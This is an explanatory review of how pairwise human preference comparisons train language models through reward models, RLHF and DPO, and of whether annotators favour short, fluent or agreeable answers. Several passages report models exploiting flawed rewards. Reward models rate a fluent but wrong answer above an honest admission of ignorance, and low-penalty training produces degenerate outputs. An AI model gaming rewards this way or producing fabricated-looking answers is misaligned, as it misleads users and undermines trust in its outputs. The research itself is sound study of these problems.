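# Pairwise human preference comparisons as a training signal, and whether they favour short, direct and agreeable answers

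## How a choice between two answers becomes a training signal

A pairwise preference comparison is a record of a prompt, two answers to it, and which answer a person preferred. Companies that build language models collect hundreds of thousands of these records and train on them so that the models produce more of what people choose. For example, suppose someone asks a chatbot whether tomatoes belong in the fridge. One answer says in a single line that they should stay on the counter because the cold dulls their flavour. The other takes four paragraphs to explain that it depends on how ripe the tomatoes are, that cut ones should go in the fridge, and that some people taste no difference. The person clicks on the one-line answer, but the record doesn't include the reason. They may have liked the brevity, the certainty or the advice itself, or they may not have read past the first paragraph of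 the longer answer.

People often claim that annotators favour short, punchy, agreeable and well-presented answers over rambling or critical ones, and that models trained on their choices come to write that way. An annotator here is anyone whose choice ends up in the data, whether a paid worker, an expert or a visitor to a public website. A punchy answer comes to the point at once, sounds sure of itself and may be witty, but it can still be long. These features need not occur together, and in most public datasets the longer answer wins more often. Length, directness, confidence, agreement and formatting therefore each need their own evidence. What that evidence can show depends on how developers collect the choices and what they do with them.

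### Why developers ask for comparisons

Developers could instead pay people to write model answers, and they do some of that too, but writing is hard. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on training with human feedback, Lambert argues that people who could not write a good answer can often still recognise one. Developers could also ask for a score, say from 1 to 5, but different people use the scale differently, and one person's scoring may drift over an afternoon. People compare two things more reliably than they score one, and in 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone showed how to turn comparisons into a scale. If people only judge which of two items has more of some quality, the proportion who pick each item is enough to place both on a scale, close together when the judgments are nearly evenly split and far apart when they are lopsided.

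For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, annotators rated each of two answers from 1 to 5 and then chose between them. When both answers had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators still leaned consistently towards one of them in 45.5% of cases. Comparisons therefore pick up distinctions that a five-point scale misses, but they are not necessarily reliable. The raw choices agreed with each other only moderately, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.489, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Kappa reached 0.878 only after the team kept the three most similar votes on each pair and removed the pairs on which annotators split.

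A comparison also loses information that a score would keep, because it records only which of the two answers was preferred. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on the subject, Lambert points out that a pair will have a winner even if both answers are wrong.

### From clicks to scores

Most developers turn clicks into numbers with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives every answer a score r and makes the chance of winning depend on the gap between two scores:

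P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. With a gap of 0.2, the higher-scoring answer has a 55% chance. This rises to 73% with a gap of 1 and 95% with a gap of 3. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Elo ratings in chess work the same way. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a report from the AI company Anthropic, equates one unit of score with about 174 Elo points.

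The model makes the strong assumption that a single scale lies behind everyone's choices. It gives the same gap of 0.2 whether everyone is nearly indifferent and picks A 55 times in 100, or 55% of people always want A and 45% always want B. It also cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Lambert adds that preferences change with context and framing, and that helpfulness, tone, length and taste are all combined into one number.

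The formula nonetheless predicts a crowd's choices well. Bai and colleagues fitted scores to part of their helpfulness data and tested them on the rest. The share of correct predictions rose with the score gap almost exactly as the formula implies. When they fitted scores to a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data, the predictions were correct slightly more often than the scores implied. The fit is good for answers like those in the data, but Bai and colleagues saw it break down when training pushed scores far above the range of scores for those answers.

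Nobody can collect votes on every possible answer, so developers train a reward model to predict them. This is a language model whose last layer puts out one number instead of the next word. For a prompt x with a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r, training lowers the quantity

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the Bradley–Terry formula again. The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the choice that the person actually made. If the reward model puts the chosen answer one unit ahead, the loss is 0.31; if it scores the two equally, 0.69; if it puts the chosen answer one unit behind, 1.31. Each update pushes the scores apart in proportion to the probability that the model had given to the wrong outcome, so surprising choices move it most. The reason for a choice appears nowhere in the calculation. Suppose that shorter answers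 win 55% of pairs and nothing else in the data predicts the winner. The reward model with the lowest loss is then one that scores the shorter answer 0.2 higher.

The next step trains the language model that will talk to users. Researchers call it the policy, written π. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise

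average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the model before this stage. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) term is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over answers that the policy writes. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the policy writes more answers that the original would rarely have written. The number β sets how heavily this difference is penalised. Developers include the KL penalty because a reward model has learned from ordinary answers, so its scores for strange ones are unreliable.

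Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) ran into the problem in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* when they trained models by reinforcement learning on an AI judge's verdicts. When β was too low, some models answered "no" to almost every statement.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without a separate reward model. The RLHF objective has a known best solution, in which π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Both answers in a comparison share a prompt, so that term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula and leaves a loss that contains only the policy, the starting model and the recorded choices:

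loss = −log σ(β · log[π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)] − β · log[π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)])

DPO training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model. The choice of β matters, because one of Zhang and colleagues' DPO models started counting upwards or repeating itself until they raised β from 0.05 to 0.2.

### Who chose, between what, and under what instruction

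A handful of datasets supply most of the public evidence on what annotators choose. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the preferences that a dataset can measure from those that its annotators express. A comparison can reveal a preference only for something on which the two answers differ. If both answers in every pair are about 150 words long, the dataset can't show whether annotators prefer shorter answers.

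Zhang and colleagues showed how much this can matter in an experiment on values rather than length. They had an AI judge pick whichever answer leaned more towards particular values, such as traditional ones, and then trained models on the picks. After DPO on answers sampled in the usual way from 21 models, a small Llama model beat its original version 56% of the time, according to the same judge. After DPO on answers that a single model had generated to differ in their values, it won 81% of the time. Both runs used the same judge and prompts, so the higher win rate in the second came from the answers on offer.

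The oldest dataset in this group is HH-RLHF (short for "helpful and harmless"), from Bai and colleagues' project. Crowdworkers in the United States chatted about whatever they liked with models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, and at each turn chose between two replies. Anthropic told them to pick the more helpful and honest one but let them decide what counted as helpful. In a separate set of conversations, the workers tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the *more* harmful one, so anyone training a harmless model has to reverse those labels. Zhang and colleagues count 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators in the public release. The workers agreed with Anthropic's own researchers about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

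Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website where unpaid visitors vote on answers by their own standards. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and picks a winner, declares a tie or rejects both as bad. The site names the models only after the vote, so their reputations don't influence it. The site's builders reported over 240,000 votes and good agreement between visitors and expert raters in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put the total number of votes above 3 million. The site ranks models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the votes. Some versions use "style control", which adds length and formatting to the fit to separate their effect from the model's.

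PRISM draws on a much broader public. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) reports on 1,500 English-speaking participants, including census-matched samples from Britain and the United States, whose conversations focused on values and controversial subjects. *PRISM-X* (2026) explains that each participant wrote an opening prompt and rated answers from up to four models on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with the underlying numbers hidden. The top-rated model then continued the conversation. Researchers later turn these ratings into comparisons. Answers were limited to 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, so PRISM cannot show how people react to very long replies.

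Zhang and colleagues built the Community Alignment dataset partly in response to PRISM. It holds 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At each turn an annotator chose among four answers from the same Llama model, most of them generated to represent diverse values. The instructions, headed "Personal Opinion Only", told annotators to disregard what the company or anyone else might value. In the first round, one of the four was the model's default answer, generated under an instruction to keep responses short while still answering fully. Movva and colleagues find that answers in Community Alignment differ mainly in topic and values and are fairly constant in style, whereas answers in PRISM differ more in style, tone and willingness to engage. PRISM is therefore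 more informative on questions of presentation.

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) uses Reddit votes as preference labels. It contains 385,000 pairs of comments in 18 subject areas, from cooking to legal advice. Both comments in a pair were written by people in answer to the same post, and the later one counts as preferred if it has the higher score. This rule is used because earlier comments have had longer to gather votes. The voters were not judging a chatbot, and may have voted for a comment because it was useful, because it was funny or because others had already voted for it.

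The MultiPref dataset, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, is useful for comparing crowdworkers' judgements with those of experts. Two ordinary crowdworkers and two people with relevant expertise compared each of its roughly 10,000 pairs of model answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, as well as overall.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets have the most detailed public instructions for annotators. In HelpSteer2-Preference, three to five annotators judged each pair. They could not declare a tie, but they could mark both answers invalid. The guidelines ranked following the prompt's instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. Annotators were to penalise needless verbosity and, when two answers tied on everything else, prefer the shorter one. Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), has 40,476 samples with answers from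 17 models, and it brought in annotators with degrees, programming experience or fluency in the relevant language. Its guidelines no longer favour brevity. Length should normally have no direct effect on the choice, but when two answers tie on everything ranked above length, annotators may use it to choose either the shorter or the longer one.

### When a preference is a bias

How to interpret a win for the shorter answer depends on these instructions. A preference for brevity becomes a bias when it overrides what the developers asked the annotator to judge, or what the annotator would endorse on reflection. The same is true of a preference for length, so "length bias" can favour shorter or longer answers.

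An annotator for HelpSteer2-Preference who settles a tie in favour of the shorter answer is following the instructions. Community Alignment asks annotators for their personal opinion, so those who prefer short answers are also doing what was asked. The bias is clearer in HH-RLHF. Anthropic told its workers that lying is not helpful, but Bai and colleagues found that the workers still often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work. These addresses made the replies look more helpful than they were.

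On Arena, where nobody tells visitors what to judge, the only remaining test is whether they would endorse their choices on reflection, which is hard to apply. Lambert traces this difficulty to work in economics. Amartya Sen argued in 1973 that choice and preference are different, and Albert Hirschman argued in 1984 that people have preferences about their own preferences. Someone may choose the flattering verdict on her essay while wishing she were a person who preferred the critical one, but the dataset records only her choice. Researchers use substitutes for reflection, such as expert judgement or fact-checking, but each introduces someone else's idea of what the annotator should want.

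Even for a plain factual question, a single choice between two answers doesn't show why the annotator made it. In an invented example from Lambert's lecture, an annotator prefers a reply that gives the date Paris became the capital and mentions the Eiffel Tower to one that just says "Paris." The annotator may have chosen the longer reply because it contained more useful information or because it looked like more work. Researchers can better separate these explanations with counterfactual pairs, in which two answers differ in one feature, such as length, and are otherwise as similar as the researchers can make them.

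Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature that merely correlates with people's choices, even if it doesn't cause them. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wrote a test pair about American presidential elections in which one reply admits ignorance and suggests a web search, while the other gives a long, fluent explanation that contains errors. Their reward models scored the long one much higher. They caution that people wrote both replies, while the reward models had been trained only on machine-written text, so the failure may partly reflect unfamiliar material. Many annotators would probably have chosen the long reply too, though few would stand by that choice once they knew about the errors.

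### Beside AI judges and automatic checks

Human comparisons are now used alongside two cheaper sources of feedback. The first is a language model that compares answers. *Constitutional AI* (2022) set an early pattern by using human choices for helpfulness and a model's choices for harmlessness. The second is an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a program passes its tests. The result can be used directly as a reward in reinforcement learning or to produce pairs in which the better answer is known.

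Automatic checks work only where there is something to verify. Wang, Zeng and colleagues give the example of an engaging story, whose pace and plot no rule can score, and note that researchers who train on rule-based rewards still stress the need for human feedback in such domains. Human choices therefore have the most influence where the manner of an answer matters most.

AI judges are harder to rule out on those grounds, because they can compare both stories and sums. Wang and colleagues object that a dataset labelled by a model can be no more accurate than the model, and that GPT-4, the usual choice for datasets of 2023, favours answers resembling its own. Better judges weaken the first objection. The NVIDIA team argue that people still add something, citing OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which were still hiring human specialists to annotate data in 2025 despite having the strongest models.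 The hiring shows that these companies think the data are worth buying, but not how large a part the data play in training.

Lambert wrote in 2026 that outsiders do not know the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models, and that collecting human data is one of the most opaque steps in the training process. He says a small contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000, and that many newer teams use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead. Demand for human judgements has also spread from training to testing. Lambert reports that Arena reached about $100 million in annualised revenue in 2026, within roughly eight months of starting to sell comparisons to companies.

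## How annotators read and choose

Suppose a paid annotator compares the two answers about tomatoes. She reads the question and most of both answers, forms an impression, perhaps wonders whether cold really dulls the flavour, and clicks on the answer she prefers. At each step, the one-line answer could gain an advantage simply by being easier to read. Researchers have measured some of these possible advantages in people reading model answers and inferred others from psychology experiments on different material, while a few are conjecture.

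### Where the reading stops

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked mouse movements, as a cheaper substitute for eye tracking, to find out what annotators read. They blurred a prompt and two answers on the screen, and people revealed the words by moving the mouse over them. A word counted as read if the mouse stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds. The team recruited 300 native English speakers online, who each judged which answer was more helpful in ten pairs. The 1,000 pairs came from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, and three people judged each one. The answers averaged about 136 words because the team had left out the longest tenth of the items.

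Annotators reading model answers skipped few words at the start and more and more towards the end. They also skipped more of the answers they rejected, 21.7 words on average against 15.6 in the ones they chose. Length doesn't explain the difference, because the rejected answers were if anything slightly shorter. De Langis and colleagues think that people often recognise the worse answer partway through and stop reading. Annotators may also lose patience with an answer and reject it without reaching the good part. The study didn't vary where the good part was, so its data can't separate the two explanations. Under either one, an answer that opens with its point should do better than one that builds up to it, though this is an inference from the skipping and wasn't measured directly.

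Overall, annotators paused on 55% of the words in the answers and 59% of those in the prompt. Readers rarely linger on words like "a" and "the", so this doesn't mean they ignored almost half the text. Annotators who agreed with each other had covered about as much of the text as those who disagreed, so skimming did not make the choices visibly less reliable. This is only weak evidence that skimming is harmless, because two people who both stop after the first paragraph can agree and both miss an error in the third.

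Annotators re-read some of the text in 54% of trials. They returned to the answer they eventually chose in 38% of cases and to the rejected one in 25%. Of those who re-read anything, 74% read their chosen answer last, which looks like a final check of a decision already made. Re-reading was more common among annotators who agreed with each other, while going back and forth between the two answers was more common among those who disagreed. Annotators showed no tendency to pick whichever answer came first.

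Uncovering text with a mouse is an odd way to read, and some people in the pilot complained that it slowed them down, so studies that record the eyes directly are a useful check. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, tracked the eyes of 24 people and found that they read preferred answers differently from the others. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) recorded both gaze and mouse while people read two unblurred answers side by side. People again paid more attention to the early part of an answer than to the rest, so the blurring did not create that pattern. When the answers were short, people reached the end quickly and went back over the text.

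### Lessons from writing for the web

The usability specialist Jakob Nielsen reported similar habits among web readers in *How Users Read on the Web* (1997). In a study he ran with John Morkes, 79% of participants always scanned a new page, and only 16% read word by word. *Follow web standards*, a page of plain-language advice from the US government, cites his later analysis of 45,237 page views. Visitors read about 18% of what was on a page, and a smaller share as the word count rose.

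In their 1997 study *Concise, SCANNABLE, and Objective*, Morkes and Nielsen also tested whether easier text makes a website more usable. They wrote a sample website in five styles, starting from the promotional prose common at the time. Their usability score combined how well people carried out tasks, what they remembered and how satisfied they were. Concise text scored 58% higher than the promotional original, text laid out for scanning 47% higher, and neutral wording 27% higher. A version with all three changes scored 124% higher.

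These effects are large, but they may not carry over to preference annotation. The score measures how well a page works for someone using it, and people comparing two versions side by side might still pick the one that scored lower. Website visitors are also usually looking for one thing on a page written for everybody, whereas a chatbot's answer responds to a particular question and an annotator is paid to read it. The original was also promotional copy, which is easier to improve than a typical model answer.

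The improved version, which combined all three changes, also lost some information. SIUE's *Writing for the Web*, a university guide, reproduces samples of the text, which was about tourist attractions in Nebraska. The improved version lists six popular places but omits the visitor numbers given in another version, such as 355,000 for Fort Robinson State Park. Someone choosing where to visit can find a name faster, but someone who asked a chatbot how popular the parks were would learn less from this version.

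### Time and the effort of checking

Paid annotators have a reason to save time, which could benefit answers that take less effort to read. De Langis and colleagues, for example, paid $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs, or less than 30 cents a pair. Psychologists have also found that people often choose faster when their preference is strong. If that held for model answers, a quick choice would indicate a clear preference.

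Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, tested whether annotators decide faster when the choice is clearer. They used MultiPref, which records how long each of a pair's four annotators took. Within a typical annotator's work, time had a correlation of 0.47 with the length of the text, where 0 is no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across the dataset, the correlation between time and how strongly the four annotators agreed was only −0.05. It strengthened to −0.08 when the team compared each annotator only with themselves, to allow for some people being slow, and returned to −0.05 when they also compared only texts of similar length. Annotators took longer over longer texts, but their speed was almost unrelated to how clear the choice was.

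The team also trained reward models that treated faster choices as stronger preferences. These scored 47.2% on RewardBench 2, a standard test, compared with 52.6% for ordinary Bradley–Terry training and 47.7% for a version that ranked the strengths at random. Using agreement among the four annotators as the measure of strength raised the score to 55.6%. Timing might work better on other datasets, because MultiPref's recorded times also included the time annotators spent rating several qualities and writing justifications.

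The idea that a hurried annotator favours the shorter or smoother answer remains a conjecture. An experiment could test it by giving people different amounts of time to compare the same pairs.

Checking an answer takes more work than reading it. To find out whether cold dulls a tomato's flavour, the annotator would have to leave the page and search for a few minutes. The longer answer makes several more claims, each needing its own search. If she checks nothing, she has to judge both answers by how they sound, and a fluent error doesn't count against the answer containing it. This too is conjecture about what annotators do, but it fits the dead web addresses in HH-RLHF, since trying one would have shown that it didn't work. Nielsen noted in his column that links and good writing both make ordinary web pages more credible.

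### Ease of reading and the halo effect

In experiments on other kinds of text, psychologists have found that a message makes a better impression when it is easy to read, whatever its content. They call this ease processing fluency. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites a 2009 review of this research as background to its study of PRISM, but does not test the effect on model answers. The suggestion that annotators mistake ease of reading for quality when they compare answers is therefore carried over from psychology.

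The halo effect is a bias in which an overall impression influences judgments of separate qualities, even when there is enough evidence to judge each one independently. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), which tests language models for the effect, traces the idea to the psychologist Edward Thorndike in 1920. An annotator might like an answer's neat layout and then rate the answer as more accurate too. Readers give most of their attention to the opening, so the first few lines might create the impression that influences how they judge the rest, though this is conjecture based on two separate findings.

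PRISM contains a pattern that looks like a halo effect. After each conversation, participants rated the answer they had preferred at the start on seven qualities, including fluency, factuality, creativity and safety. Chen and colleagues averaged these ratings for each of the 21 models and found a mean correlation of 0.92 between the seven averages. Models rated as more fluent also tended to be rated as more factual and creative. A halo effect would produce this pattern, but so would some models being better at everything. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to show people the same content in two layouts and ask which version was more accurate.

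### What people say they want

Developers could ask annotators what swayed them if annotators knew. Before their first conversation, PRISM participants said how important each of the seven qualities was to them. Chen and colleagues compared these priorities with the scores that 1,396 participants then gave to 29,347 answers. They devised a measure of each quality that could be computed from the text, such as the number of numerals and capitalised words per 100 words for "factual and informative".

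People who cared more about a quality gave hardly any extra credit to answers that had more of it, as measured by features the researchers could count in the text. The extra credit averaged 0.09 points on a 100-point scale (95% interval −0.08 to 0.25) for a typical increase in both how much someone cared and how much of the feature an answer had. The measures may be partly at fault, because an answer full of numbers need not be factual. When the researchers instead used other participants' impressions of each model, people did give higher scores to models that others had found strong on the quality they cared about. This effect was clear but still less than one point.

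Length had the strongest link with scores of any feature the team measured, but the survey had no question about it. Some participants mentioned it in written comments. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations rewarded length less, so they had some idea of their own taste. Even so, the estimates, taken at face value, imply that a participant would have to ask for brevity in about nine out of ten conversations before longer answers stopped scoring higher. This figure is rough, because the team found the requests by matching phrases, and an independent coder's check suggested that this caught only about a fifth of them.

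The reasons people gave for their choices were closely associated with how well they thought the answer had done on the quality in question (standardised association 0.55), but barely with the text measure for that quality (0.03). An annotator who says she chose an answer because it was factual is probably describing how factual it seemed to her. Even that impression may be partly hindsight, since PRISM participants gave their impressions and reasons together, after the conversation had ended. Chen and colleagues also point to psychology experiments in which people explained choices they had not made.

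Annotators' stated priorities did not help predict their choices either. A model with no information about the annotator put 65.8% of unseen pairs in the right order. The researchers tried four ways of adding the priorities to the model, and none detectably improved its accuracy.

### The same choice three days later

The same person can also choose differently when repeating a comparison. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, 87 people judged pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal details. Three days later, ten of the participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of them (68%). They did so in 34 of the 46 comparisons (74%) where they had originally called one answer "much better", and in 17 of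 the 29 (59%) where they had called it "slightly better".

The researchers had picked pairs of answers that differed substantially. To see how much chance 68% implies, suppose everyone has a favourite in each pair and picks it 80% of the time. They would then make the same choice twice in 68% of cases, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The real participants could also answer "about the same", and moving to that counted as a change, so fewer than a third of the choices may have switched from one answer to the other. The sample is also small, so sampling error alone is about ten percentage points in either direction, and it could be more because there were only ten people.

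Annotators' rate of agreement with themselves is still low enough to affect how other figures should be read. De Langis and colleagues' annotators agreed with the original HH-RLHF labels 59% of the time, close to the 63% agreement between Anthropic's workers and its researchers. Some of the disagreement may come from people who would have disagreed with themselves, rather than from differences in taste, but the tasks differ too much to work out how much. The memory researchers responded by keeping only the "much better" choices for their modelling experiments. This makes the labels more stable, but it also removes the close calls, where a small advantage in presentation seems most likely to decide the outcome.

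In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that some recorded judgments do not reflect any preference. They start from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to the answers they gave when asked again. Many apparently had no opinion and answered because they were asked. Psychologists later found that people often construct a preference on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind.

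Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent scoring in PRISM by comparing scores that the same participant had given to identical or nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of 683 cases, or 20%, the two scores were at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale. The team then examined the 44 of these in which the prompt, answer and model were exactly the same. In one, a participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The team judged that the participant had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases and had made one up at the time in 14. For instance, one participant scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time. The answer could have seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Because the scores differed in all 44 cases, they illustrate kinds of inconsistency but don't show how common each kind is.

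This evidence concerns scores for single answers, and an unstable score does not always mean an unstable choice. An answer whose score drops from 87 to 54 may still be chosen over the other one. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete answers can be easier than answering an abstract question, and that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They also accept that training on a weak preference can be reasonable, such as one that favours the same answer in 75% of contexts. They object to training on a judgment when the annotator had no preference to begin with, or when the judgment depends on something a model should not learn, such as the wording of the question or the order of the answers.

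Random inconsistency would tend to cancel out over many annotators, but the inconsistency in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, did not look random. The less consistent annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent ones, and leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers did not test whether reward models trained on the filtered data would be any better, nor did they look at style. It is also conjecture, but people with no view on the content of two answers may choose the one that is easier to read.

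### When length looks like thoroughness

An annotator who doesn't check an answer may also be drawn to a long one. She can see four paragraphs about tomatoes without verifying any of them, and she may take the length as a sign that the answer is thorough. The one-line answer then looks careless, even if it is right.

This account of what annotators think is conjecture, but PRISM offers some support from model answers. Chen and colleagues found that participants perceived longer answers as somewhat more factual and informative, and as covering more viewpoints. The number of figures and names per 100 words was almost unrelated to how factual an answer seemed. The participants may still have been right, because a longer answer with the same density of detail contains more facts in total. The associations with length were small, at about 0.09 of a standard deviation, and most answers were short,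 with a median of 57 words.

In one of de Langis and colleagues' pairs, someone asks for interesting flavourings to mix into beef patties. One reply suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix in a single sentence. The other, longer reply brings up mayonnaise and mustard, claims that the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is its use as a weapon, and offers more recipes. An annotator lingered over the remark about the weapon but still chose that reply. They may have found it more generous, or it may have made them laugh, but the mouse movements cannot show which.

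## Do annotators prefer short answers or long ones?

In most public datasets, people choose the longer of two answers more often than the shorter one. But when researchers lengthen an answer while trying to keep its content the same, people usually choose the shorter version. The same annotator could make both choices if she wants the extra content that longer answers usually contain but dislikes the extra reading.

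### How often the longer answer wins

Scale AI, a company that sells training data, runs Showdown, a public ranking of models. People use its chat application for whatever they like, and it sometimes offers them a second answer from another model. They can decline before seeing either answer. If they accept, the application shows both answers side by side without the models' names, and users choose left, right, both good or both bad.

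According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens (about 1,500 words) shorter than its rival wins 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer wins 67%. People can also call a tie. If being on the left or right doesn't affect an answer's chances, about 13% of these comparisons are ties and the longer answer wins 77% of the rest.

Most pairs of answers differ by much less than 1,500 words. A 77% win rate corresponds to a score gap of about 1.2 on the Bradley–Terry scale. If every token contributed equally to that gap, an answer 100 tokens longer than its rival would win only 51.5% of the time. The real relationship may not be linear, but annotators could strongly prefer much longer answers and still have almost no preference when the difference in length is small.

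Showdown's users ask their own questions, mostly everyday ones, so they have less reason than paid crowdworkers to reward an answer for looking thorough. But they are not typical of the public. Their median age is 31, and 89% have a college degree.

The two answers also come from different models, and a model that writes at length may be better overall. Scale AI partly allowed for this by estimating each model's strength together with the effects of length, formatting and loading time, and still found that people favoured longer answers. When it adjusted the ranking for length alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tends to write long answers, fell from first place to fourth, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from fifth to tenth. People also favoured answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take a wait as a sign of a more thorough answer, but warns that something unmeasured could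 explain the pattern.

This adjustment controls for which model wrote an answer but not for what the answer contains. A model's longer answers usually contain more information, so the estimated effect of length may still include the effect of content.

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, examined length as one of many features in existing datasets. They had an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each pair and mark which answer was more concise, which was more verbose, and so on. It could also mark both or neither. They then compared these marks with people's choices, using a measure called strength:

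strength = (2p − 1) × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the AI marked just one answer. p is the share of those pairs, excluding ties, in which the person chose the marked answer. The part in brackets is the team's version of Cohen's kappa, with chance agreement set at 50%. For example, if the AI marks one answer as more concise in 8,000 of 10,000 pairs, and people choose that answer in 3,550 of the 8,000, then p is 44.4%, kappa is −0.11, relevance is 0.8 and strength is −0.09. A strength near zero can mean people are evenly split or the two answers rarely differ on the feature.

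In 10,000 English conversations from Arena, the real strength of "more concise" was also −0.09, while that of "more verbose" was 0.16. The effects were larger in MultiPref, ranging across four sets of human choices from −0.26 to −0.32 for "more concise" and from 0.30 to 0.37 for "more verbose". Because relevance can't exceed 1, a strength of 0.30 means that people chose the more verbose answer at least 65% of the time when the AI had marked one as more verbose and they had a preference. The preference for verbosity in PRISM was similar to Arena's, which fits the earlier finding that length was more strongly linked to PRISM scores than any other feature measured.

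Findeis and colleagues stress that these are correlations. A verbose answer may win because it gives more examples, which people in the Arena data also favoured. The strengths of two features also don't show which one people care about more, because a feature that rarely differs between answers gets a low strength even if people care about it a great deal. "More factually correct" had a strength of only 0.11 in the Arena data, below verbosity, but two answers are often both correct, whereas they nearly always differ in length.

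### Where length makes little difference

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, found no preference for length. They had a small model, Alpaca-7B, write five answers to each instruction, and people compared the answers in pairs. Over 1,800 comparisons, the preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words. When people rated single answers from 1 to 7, the ratings did not rise with length. Answers rated 3 averaged 49.7 words, and those rated 7 averaged 48.3.

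The team had limited the answers to 128 tokens, or about 100 words, so the two answers in a pair could not differ in length nearly as much as those in Showdown. The same model also wrote both answers, so the longer one could not win by coming from a better model. Bansal and colleagues caution that their result does not show that people in general are indifferent to length. Equal averages can also hide opposite preferences. If people wanted the longer answer to a question about cooking and the shorter one to a question about a date, the two effects could cancel out.

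In HH-RLHF, chosen answers are slightly longer than rejected ones. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reports averages of 956 and 940 characters, a difference of just under three words. These averages probably include the whole conversation leading up to each reply, because the paper's sample records do. That conversation is the same for both answers, so including it doesn't change the difference in characters but makes it smaller as a percentage. Sixteen characters are less than 2% of 940, but they would be about 5% of a 300-character reply.

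The small average also reflects which pairs are in the dataset. Oprea and Bâra found that most pairs differed very little in length. The number of records they used matches the full public release, which also contains the harmlessness conversations, where a brief refusal may be the better reply.

In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) grouped HH-RLHF pairs by the difference in length between the two replies and found that people tended to choose the longer one. An average over all pairs can hide this tendency when most are close in length.

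### When the extra words add little

To separate length from content, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other. GPT-4o answered 100 one-sentence questions from Arena, lengthened each answer under an instruction to change nothing else, and then shortened the long version again. People compared the long version with the re-shortened one, so both had been through the same kind of machine editing.

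Three people judged each pair, and the team took the majority verdict. The padded version won 33.7% of the time, which matches 30 of the 89 pairs that produced a winner. With so few pairs, the sampling error is about ten percentage points in either direction. The preference for the shorter version is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

Majority voting also makes a mild preference look stronger. If each judge had a 39% chance of choosing the padded version, at least two out of three would choose it in only 34% of pairs. The judges did not agree closely on individual pairs. They averaged 0.72 on a measure that scores a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one split as two thirds. Three people choosing at random between the two answers would average 0.75, although the judges could also vote for a tie, which lowers their score. The result shows that the judges leaned towards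 shorter answers overall, but not that they widely agreed on which answers were too long.

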